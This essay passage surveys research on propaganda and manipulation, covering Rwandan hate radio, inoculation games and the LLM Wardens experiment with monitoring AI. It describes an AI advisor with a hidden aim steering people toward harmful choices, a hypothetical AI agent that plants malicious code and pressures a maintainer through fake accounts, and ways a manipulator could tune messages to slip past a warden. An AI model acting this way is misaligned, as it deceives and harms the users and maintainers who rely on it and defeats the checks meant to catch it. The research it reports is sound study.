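| Organised, mostly by militias | 77,000 | 6,000 | 16,000 |
| By other civilians | 432,000 | About 29,000 | None detected |

Altogether, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of the total. Interviews by other researchers suggest that the broadcasts persuaded a small number of local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in neighbouring villages. This would be a two-step flow, but it happened only within the militias, which already had members and leaders in many places.

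Another possible explanation is that the killers crossed village boundaries themselves. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that the station sometimes broadcast where particular victims were hiding. Militia members could have heard this, walked to the next village and killed there, and the courts would have recorded the crime in that village. The message may then have changed nobody's mind in the village where the killing happened. The harm to the victims would be much the same, but the figures would be much weaker evidence for the idea of human conduits.

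The broadcasts made it clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. Even the direct effect may have come from this assurance rather than from changing what listeners thought of Tutsi. Someone who already hated his neighbours, or wanted their land, may have needed nothing more. Radio in Nazi Germany may have worked in a similar way where antisemitism was already strong.

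### How much the Rwandan broadcasts mattered

The political scientist Scott Straus had earlier disputed the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he argues that RTLM probably did not reach the whole country, although the killing took place throughout it. Fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, but people could listen together. At the trial of RTLM's founders, a technician testified that the station had only two transmitters, one serving the capital and some surrounding areas, and a weaker one in the west.

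Straus also compared the dates when killing began in about two-thirds of the country's districts with four guesses about where people could hear the station, and none clearly matched. The violence started early in some of the most mountainous areas, where radio reception should have been poor. The trial judgment listed about ten occasions when RTLM named people or places and attacks followed. Straus notes that even 20 times as many would be a tiny fraction of all the attacks. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the full version of his study, also drew on interviews with perpetrators. He concluded that the station had a "marginal but real" effect, mostly by helping extremist leaders coordinate and take control.

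That conclusion is closer to Yanagizawa-Drott's than it first appears. If the station was responsible for 10% of the perpetrators, the other 90% would have taken part without it, so radio was not the main cause. But so many people took part that 10% of them is still tens of thousands.

Danning doubts even the 10%, mainly because a radio signal does not show that anyone was listening. Several studies of radio and television elsewhere used surveys or subscription records to check that people with better reception listened or watched more, but Yanagizawa-Drott had to rely on the signal alone. The signal was also weak in most places. In the typical village it covered only 10% of the area, and in more than a fifth of villages it covered none.

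Danning then tested whether information about radio reception helped to predict the violence in villages left out of the calculation. The information made almost no difference, according to FIRE, the American free speech organisation where he worked. He takes this as a sign that the broadcasts probably did not cause much violence, but he accepts that some of them helped people who were already killing.

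The test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Seat belts save many lives, but knowing whether a driver wears one hardly helps to predict whether that driver will die on the road this year, because so few drivers do. Similarly, a station could cause a tenth of the violence and still be of little use for predicting which villages would suffer most, because the villages differed in so many other ways. Danning's point about listening is harder to answer, because there are no records of who heard the station. The figure of 51,000 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate that could be a good deal too high.

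### Radio in Croatia and Facebook in Germany

A broadcast can cause hostility that its makers did not intend. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014), Stefano DellaVigna and four colleagues studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border about a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Many Croats who could receive Serbian public radio listened to it, mostly for non-political programmes. The station was meant for people in Serbia, and its nationalist content offended Croats. In villages with reception, extreme Croatian nationalists won more votes and there was more anti-Serb graffiti. In a laboratory experiment, listening to the station also made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

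The listeners had not come to agree with the broadcasts. They seem to have drawn conclusions about Serbs in general from one station, and the Serbs living among them faced the consequences. This study did check who was listening, so it avoids the main objection to the Rwandan research.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. They counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a party opposed to immigration. When these posts became more common, attacks rose more in towns with many Facebook users than in similar towns with few.

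News about refugees could have caused both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet stopped working. People could still follow the news on television, but the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. This is good evidence that social media helped to spread the violence. It does not show that any particular attacker had read the posts, because Müller and Schwarz compared towns, not individuals. They also measured local Facebook use only indirectly, by counting how many people in each town were active on Nutella's German Facebook page.

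### An AI agent and a software maintainer

An AI system can also act against someone who never chose to deal with it. For example, an AI agent might submit malicious code to a software project and create fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who may not know that an AI is involved.

Several accounts that were probably fake urged the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used piece of free software, to accept help. The helper he accepted later added a hidden security flaw, which was discovered in 2024.

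### The leaflets on Iwo Jima

Propaganda may harm people even when it persuades none of its intended audience. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison began a 1983 article with a story from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. The Japanese dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American troops with white officers, telling the men that Japan had no quarrel with them and encouraging them to surrender or desert. Davison knew of no sign that any of the men were tempted, but the unit withdrew the next day. He suspected that the leaflets had influenced the white officers, who expected the leaflets to persuade the men.

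The evidence for this story is weak. Davison heard it second-hand in 1949 or 1950 and published it more than 30 years later. Nalty's history of Black Marines, *The Right to Fight*, names four Black companies on Iwo Jima but mentions neither leaflets nor a withdrawal. Two of the companies were still there on 26 March, ten days after American commanders declared the island secure, and helped fight off a final Japanese attack. The book does not cover the Black Army units that also served on the island, so it does not rule the story out.

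Friedman's *Race as a Military Propaganda Theme* reproduces German leaflets of this kind from both world wars. One from 1918 promised Black American soldiers heated rooms and plenty of food if they surrendered, and several from Italy in 1944 were headed "Rich (white) man's war, poor (colored) man's fight". So it is plausible that the Japanese tried something similar, but the claim that officers withdrew a unit because of it rests on Davison's memory.

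### The third-person effect

Davison used the story to introduce what he called the third-person effect, in which people tend to expect a message to influence others more than themselves and may act on that expectation. He also cited two American surveys from 1945, quoted in *The Third Person Effect* (Monck, 2007). Nearly four in five people said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change.

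Later research strongly supports the first part of the idea. In 2000, Bryant Paul, Michael Salwen and Michel Dupagne combined 32 tests and found that, on average, people expected others to be influenced much more than they would be themselves (a correlation of 0.50). This gap grows when people compare themselves with strangers or when being influenced would be embarrassing. It can shrink or reverse when being influenced seems admirable, as with a campaign against drunk driving.

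The gap does not show which of the two judgements is wrong. Davison raised the possibility that people overestimate how gullible others are, and also that they fail to notice how much they have been influenced themselves. Experiments on persuasion suggest that both can happen. Most single messages move people only slightly, but people of all parties tend to move, including those who dislike the message.

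*The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*, a 2023 review, treats the effect on behaviour separately, and the evidence for it is weaker. In surveys, people who think that pornography or violent television affects others more than themselves are more willing to censor it. This generally isn't true of news and political material. The surveys also cannot show whether the belief came before the support for censorship, because someone who already wants to ban a programme has a reason to say it corrupts other people.

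People can also cause harm when each of them acts reasonably on what others might believe. Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with equal savings and enough cash to repay 200 of them at short notice. A false rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Only 50 customers believe it, and the bank could easily pay them. But if another 200 who think the rumour is false withdraw their money because they expect others to panic, the bank will run out of cash. The 800 customers it cannot repay will include some who never heard the rumour.

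### Calling true stories fake

When people know how easy it is to forge evidence, liars can more plausibly dismiss true reports as fake. A politician caught in a real scandal can say that the story was invented, and voters may believe the denial. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. These false denials can hurt people who had nothing to do with any forgery, such as a journalist who reported the facts accurately or a victim whose complaint was true.

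Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about real scandals involving politicians, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. When the story was in writing, the false denial raised support for the politician, even among people from other parties. The denial worked better than apologising or keeping quiet.

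False denials mostly failed when people saw the scandal on video. The denials also did not reduce people's general trust in the media, so one such lie may do limited damage beyond the scandal itself. But these experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was common. People have much more reason to accept a denial if they think 40 in a hundred political videos are fake than if they think one in a hundred is, so video evidence may protect the public less than it used to.

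### Discrediting an idea through its advocates

The LessWrong writer who described human conduits also argues that a government or technology company can stop people from considering an idea by arranging for ridiculous or disreputable people to promote it. Onlookers then avoid the idea for fear of losing status. The writer calls this a "clown attack" and is more than 70% confident that governments and intelligence agencies use it deliberately.

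There is good evidence that an unpopular advocate can reduce support for an idea. In survey experiments published in 2012, the political scientist Stephen Nicholson found that Americans supported a policy less when they learned that a leader of the opposing party backed it. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that onlookers became less supportive of a movement when its protesters used extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property.

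It can be reasonable to be wary of an idea that only cranks support, since we might expect a well-founded idea to attract some careful people too. But someone may have arranged for the cranks to be the most visible supporters, and onlookers usually cannot tell when this has happened. In that case, the cranks' prominence is not evidence about whether the idea is sound.

But disreputable advocates can sometimes help a cause. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that when one group in a movement used radical tactics, people became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates seemed reasonable by comparison. Someone who planted extremists in a movement to discredit it could therefore help its moderates.

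Governments have tried to discredit movements in secret. In 1967 the FBI ordered its offices to "discredit" and "neutralize" Black nationalist organisations, and its methods included informants and forged letters. This does not show that officials used ridiculous advocates to put the public off an idea, or that doing so would have worked. There is also no direct evidence that technology companies use this tactic, though the writer argues that it would be very hard to detect.

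One of the writer's main examples also counts against the theory. According to the writer, the idea that COVID-19 escaped from a Chinese laboratory became unthinkable because right-wing conspiracy theorists promoted it. Many scientists and journalists did dismiss the idea in 2020, and some may have kept quiet to avoid being associated with those theorists. But in a July 2021 poll by Politico and Harvard, 52% of Americans said they believed the virus had come from a laboratory leak.

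## Whether people can be trained to resist manipulation

Short courses, games and videos can teach people to recognise common manipulation tricks, at least for a few weeks. Researchers disagree about whether this training helps people tell true news from false or mainly makes them doubt both. In one small experiment, an AI that monitored conversations and warned people about manipulation cut the manipulator's success by more than half, though it also made some people less willing to take good advice.

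### Inoculation against persuasion

*Stopping the Spread of Misinformation*, an article from the American science advocacy group UCS, dates the idea of psychological inoculation to the 1960s, when Americans feared that enemy troops might brainwash captured soldiers. William McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare the mind for a real attack, just as the weakened virus in a vaccine prepares the body for the real virus. An inoculation warns people that someone will attack their belief, shows them a weak version of the attack and explains what is wrong with it.

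McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first test in 1961. They chose beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal, because people have no practice defending them. Some students read arguments supporting the belief, while others read arguments against it together with rebuttals. When the students later read a strong attack on the belief, those who had read the rebutted arguments held on to it better than those who had read only supporting arguments or nothing. In a companion experiment, the protection extended to arguments the students had not seen rebutted, so they had not just memorised the rebuttals.

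The method protects a belief whether or not it is true. Another undisputed belief in McGuire's experiments was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year, which doctors no longer recommend.

### Videos and games

McGuire's method required the inoculator to know which belief someone would attack. Modern researchers try to avoid this by teaching people the techniques behind many different false claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five 90-second videos, each about one technique. One explains false dichotomies, in which a speaker pretends that there are only two choices. The examples were humorous and non-political so that viewers would not feel that the video was attacking their side.

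In five experiments with 5,416 Americans, people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one and then rated ten social media posts, about half of which used the technique. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the trained group was at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
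|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Contradictory arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest effects could be due to chance. People learned to name the techniques fairly well, but what they trusted changed much less, and what they said they would share usually changed even less.

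The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube asked some of these viewers, and a similar group who had not seen a video, to identify the manipulation technique in a single headline. In total, 22,632 people answered. Viewers did better by at most about 4.5 percentage points. This was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, below the 0.10 that Roozenbeek and colleagues had set before the test as the smallest effect worth caring about. The question tested only whether people could recognise a technique, so the result does not show that anyone believed fewer falsehoods.

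How long the effects of training last depends partly on its form. In five experiments published in 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that texts and videos could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of a game faded faster. Reminders made the effects last longer.

The best-known game is *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. People have played it more than a million times. In most early studies, players rated false news as less reliable after playing than before.

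### Discrimination and general distrust

People can catch more false news stories by getting better at telling them from true ones, which psychologists call discrimination, or just by becoming more suspicious of everything. But if they only become more suspicious, they will also doubt more true stories.

To separate the two, researchers need to know how people treat true stories as well as false ones. If the task is to flag false items, the hit rate is the share of false items that someone flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true items they flag by mistake. A standard measure of discrimination is:

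d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags true and false items equally often has a d′ of 0, however suspicious they are.

Suppose a training course has these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False items flagged | 60% | 75% |
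| True items flagged | 20% | 34% |
| d′ | 0.25 + 0.84 ≈ 1.1 | 0.67 + 0.41 ≈ 1.1 |

After the course, people are more likely to say "false" but no better at telling true from false. A researcher who looked only at the first row would mistakenly call the course a success.

This can do harm because most news people see is true. If 40 of every 1,000 stories are false, the course would lead someone to catch six more false stories but also to wrongly reject about 134 more true ones.

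### The dispute over inoculation games

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, using a more flexible measure of discrimination than d′. They argued that in most of the experiments, the games made players more likely to call any item false without clearly improving their ability to tell true news from fake.

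The largest study, with 13,564 players, found a small improvement of 0.17 standard deviations in players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. But its false headlines were invented, while its two true ones had been major news, so many players would already have known that those two were true. In an experiment with the COVID-19 game, players got better at telling true from false, but so did a control group who had not played it.

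Independent researchers have had similar results. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of Canadian students each repeated an earlier experiment, with 353 participants in total. Playing the game *Bad News* lowered belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in true tweets by 0.51. Participants' ability to tell true tweets from false ones did not change.

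A study of 1,002 people in India found a much larger benefit, but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no improvement, although their sample was too small to detect a very slight one.

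The inoculation researchers replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments involving 37,025 people. It found that games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford calls the report's standards very high but points out that all the data came from the proponents' own research group. If their experiments shared a flaw, such as false headlines that were unrealistically easy to spot, pooling more experiments would not remove it.

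Another analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion. It pooled 30 experiments involving 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy lessons did not improve people's ability to tell true news from false overall, but did make them readier to call things false. Paying people for correct answers improved that ability without making them more suspicious. This suggests that people already have some ability to spot false news but do not always make the effort.

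Test design may explain part of the growth in suspicion. The American Psychological Association's statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* notes that people can become more sceptical when a study contains more false items than true ones. The study with Canadian students used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, so participants had good reason to become suspicious. But the control group saw the same tweets and became much less suspicious than the people who played *Bad News*, so the mix of items cannot explain the whole effect.

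On this evidence, we can't yet say whether inoculation makes people better at telling reliable content from misleading content. The case for it would be much stronger if independent teams had reproduced its inventors' results, but for the game *Bad News* they mostly have not.

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why *Bad News* might fail. The game teaches people to recognise false news but gives them little practice with true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches, such as polarising language, also appear in reputable newspapers. And people often judge headlines by intuition, which explicit rules may not improve. The researchers think practice with immediate feedback could work better, as it has when people learn to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Adding feedback exercises to the game has improved people's ability to tell true news from false, but so far only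 slightly.

### Side effects on belief in true information

Even without training, people tend to be too sceptical of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations, but were better at recognising false stories as false than true stories as true. Training that makes people more suspicious would lead them to doubt more true stories, which is already their more common mistake.

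Other ways of fighting misinformation can also make people more suspicious. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong social media posts containing fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage about misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two false ones that the researchers had made up, on a scale from 1 to 4.

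In the United States, fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 to 0.37 points. News coverage of misinformation lowered it by 0.14 to 0.27 points, but also lowered belief in true claims by about 0.13 points. Tips on spotting biased news lowered belief in true claims by about 0.10 points and did not clearly reduce belief in false ones. The results in Poland were similar, but none of the effects in Hong Kong were statistically significant.

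Only the fact-checks clearly improved people's ability to tell false claims from true ones, and only in the United States. One kind of news coverage made Poles worse at it. Hoes and colleagues had written new versions of all three approaches to avoid these side effects, for example by telling people that misinformation is less common than they might think, but the new versions did little better.

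When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared. A single warning about fake news is therefore unlikely to do lasting harm. The experiment cannot show what happens to people who see such warnings every day for years.

### An AI that warns people during a conversation

Training has to prepare people for manipulation they may not meet for months. A second AI that read a person's conversation with a chatbot as it happened could warn them when they need it. Unlike instructing the chatbot to tell the truth, this would not require the cooperation of whoever runs the chatbot.

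*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with advice from an AI: whom to hire, which business strategy to present to a board, which fund to invest in, and how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant. The AI gave honest help with two of the decisions, chosen at random, and had a hidden aim in the other two, such as steering the person towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

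Some participants also had a "warden", a less capable AI model that read every message. When it flagged possible manipulation, it privately explained why to the participant and suggested how to respond. It could not block or change the other AI's messages.

People chose what the manipulative AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The first figure overstates the AI's influence, because some people would have made that choice anyway, but the difference between the groups is good evidence that the warden helped. It helped most with the investment decision, where it cut the manipulator's success rate by 45 percentage points, and least with the hiring decision, where the 19-point reduction could have been due to chance.

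The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the AI had no hidden aim, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. Some of the interference was harmless. People who were warned about sharing a folder usually offered to send only the files the assistant needed.

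The warden did more than make people distrust AI, since it reduced the success of manipulation far more than that of honest advice. But whether it would do more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose ten of every 1,000 conversations involve a hidden aim. At the rates in the experiment, a warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and cause about 85. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, it would be worth using only if more than about one conversation in five was manipulative. It could still be worthwhile for decisions where manipulation is common or very harmful, such as whether to send money to someone met online.

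The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI model replaced the human. Wardens cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%. Wardens no more capable than the model they were protecting were almost as effective as wardens that matched the manipulator, limiting its success rate to 13.5% compared with 10.8%. However, individual models predicted people's behaviour poorly. Telling the model to be sceptical worked about as well as some of the wardens, so part of the benefit may have come from general caution.

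It isn't yet clear why the warden was effective with people. People may have followed its advice, or they may have become more careful just because it was there. The experiment also doesn't show how well a warden would work against a manipulator designed to get past it. A fraudster could test messages on a popular warden until they raised no alarm, or use only true statements, which would be harder for the warden to flag.

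### Who controls the warden

A warden also influences what people believe. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and its false alarms led some of them to reject good advice. Someone who controlled a widely used warden could influence people by deciding which arguments it flagged. For example, a company could make its warden harsher on rival products, or a government could have one label criticism of its policies as manipulation. Users would have trouble noticing, because they would be relying on the warden to detect attempts to mislead them.

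This could happen unintentionally. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model's existing biases might make it more suspicious of some values or groups of people than others. A warden also has to read private conversations, which may include details about health, money or relationships.

They suggest running wardens on the user's own device to protect privacy. This may be practical, since fairly weak models worked well in the simulations. It would also make it easier for people to choose a warden not made by the chatbot's company. Outside researchers could check wardens for bias by giving them the same argument for opposite political positions and comparing how often they raise an alarm. But people who choose their own warden may prefer one that flags only views they already dislike.
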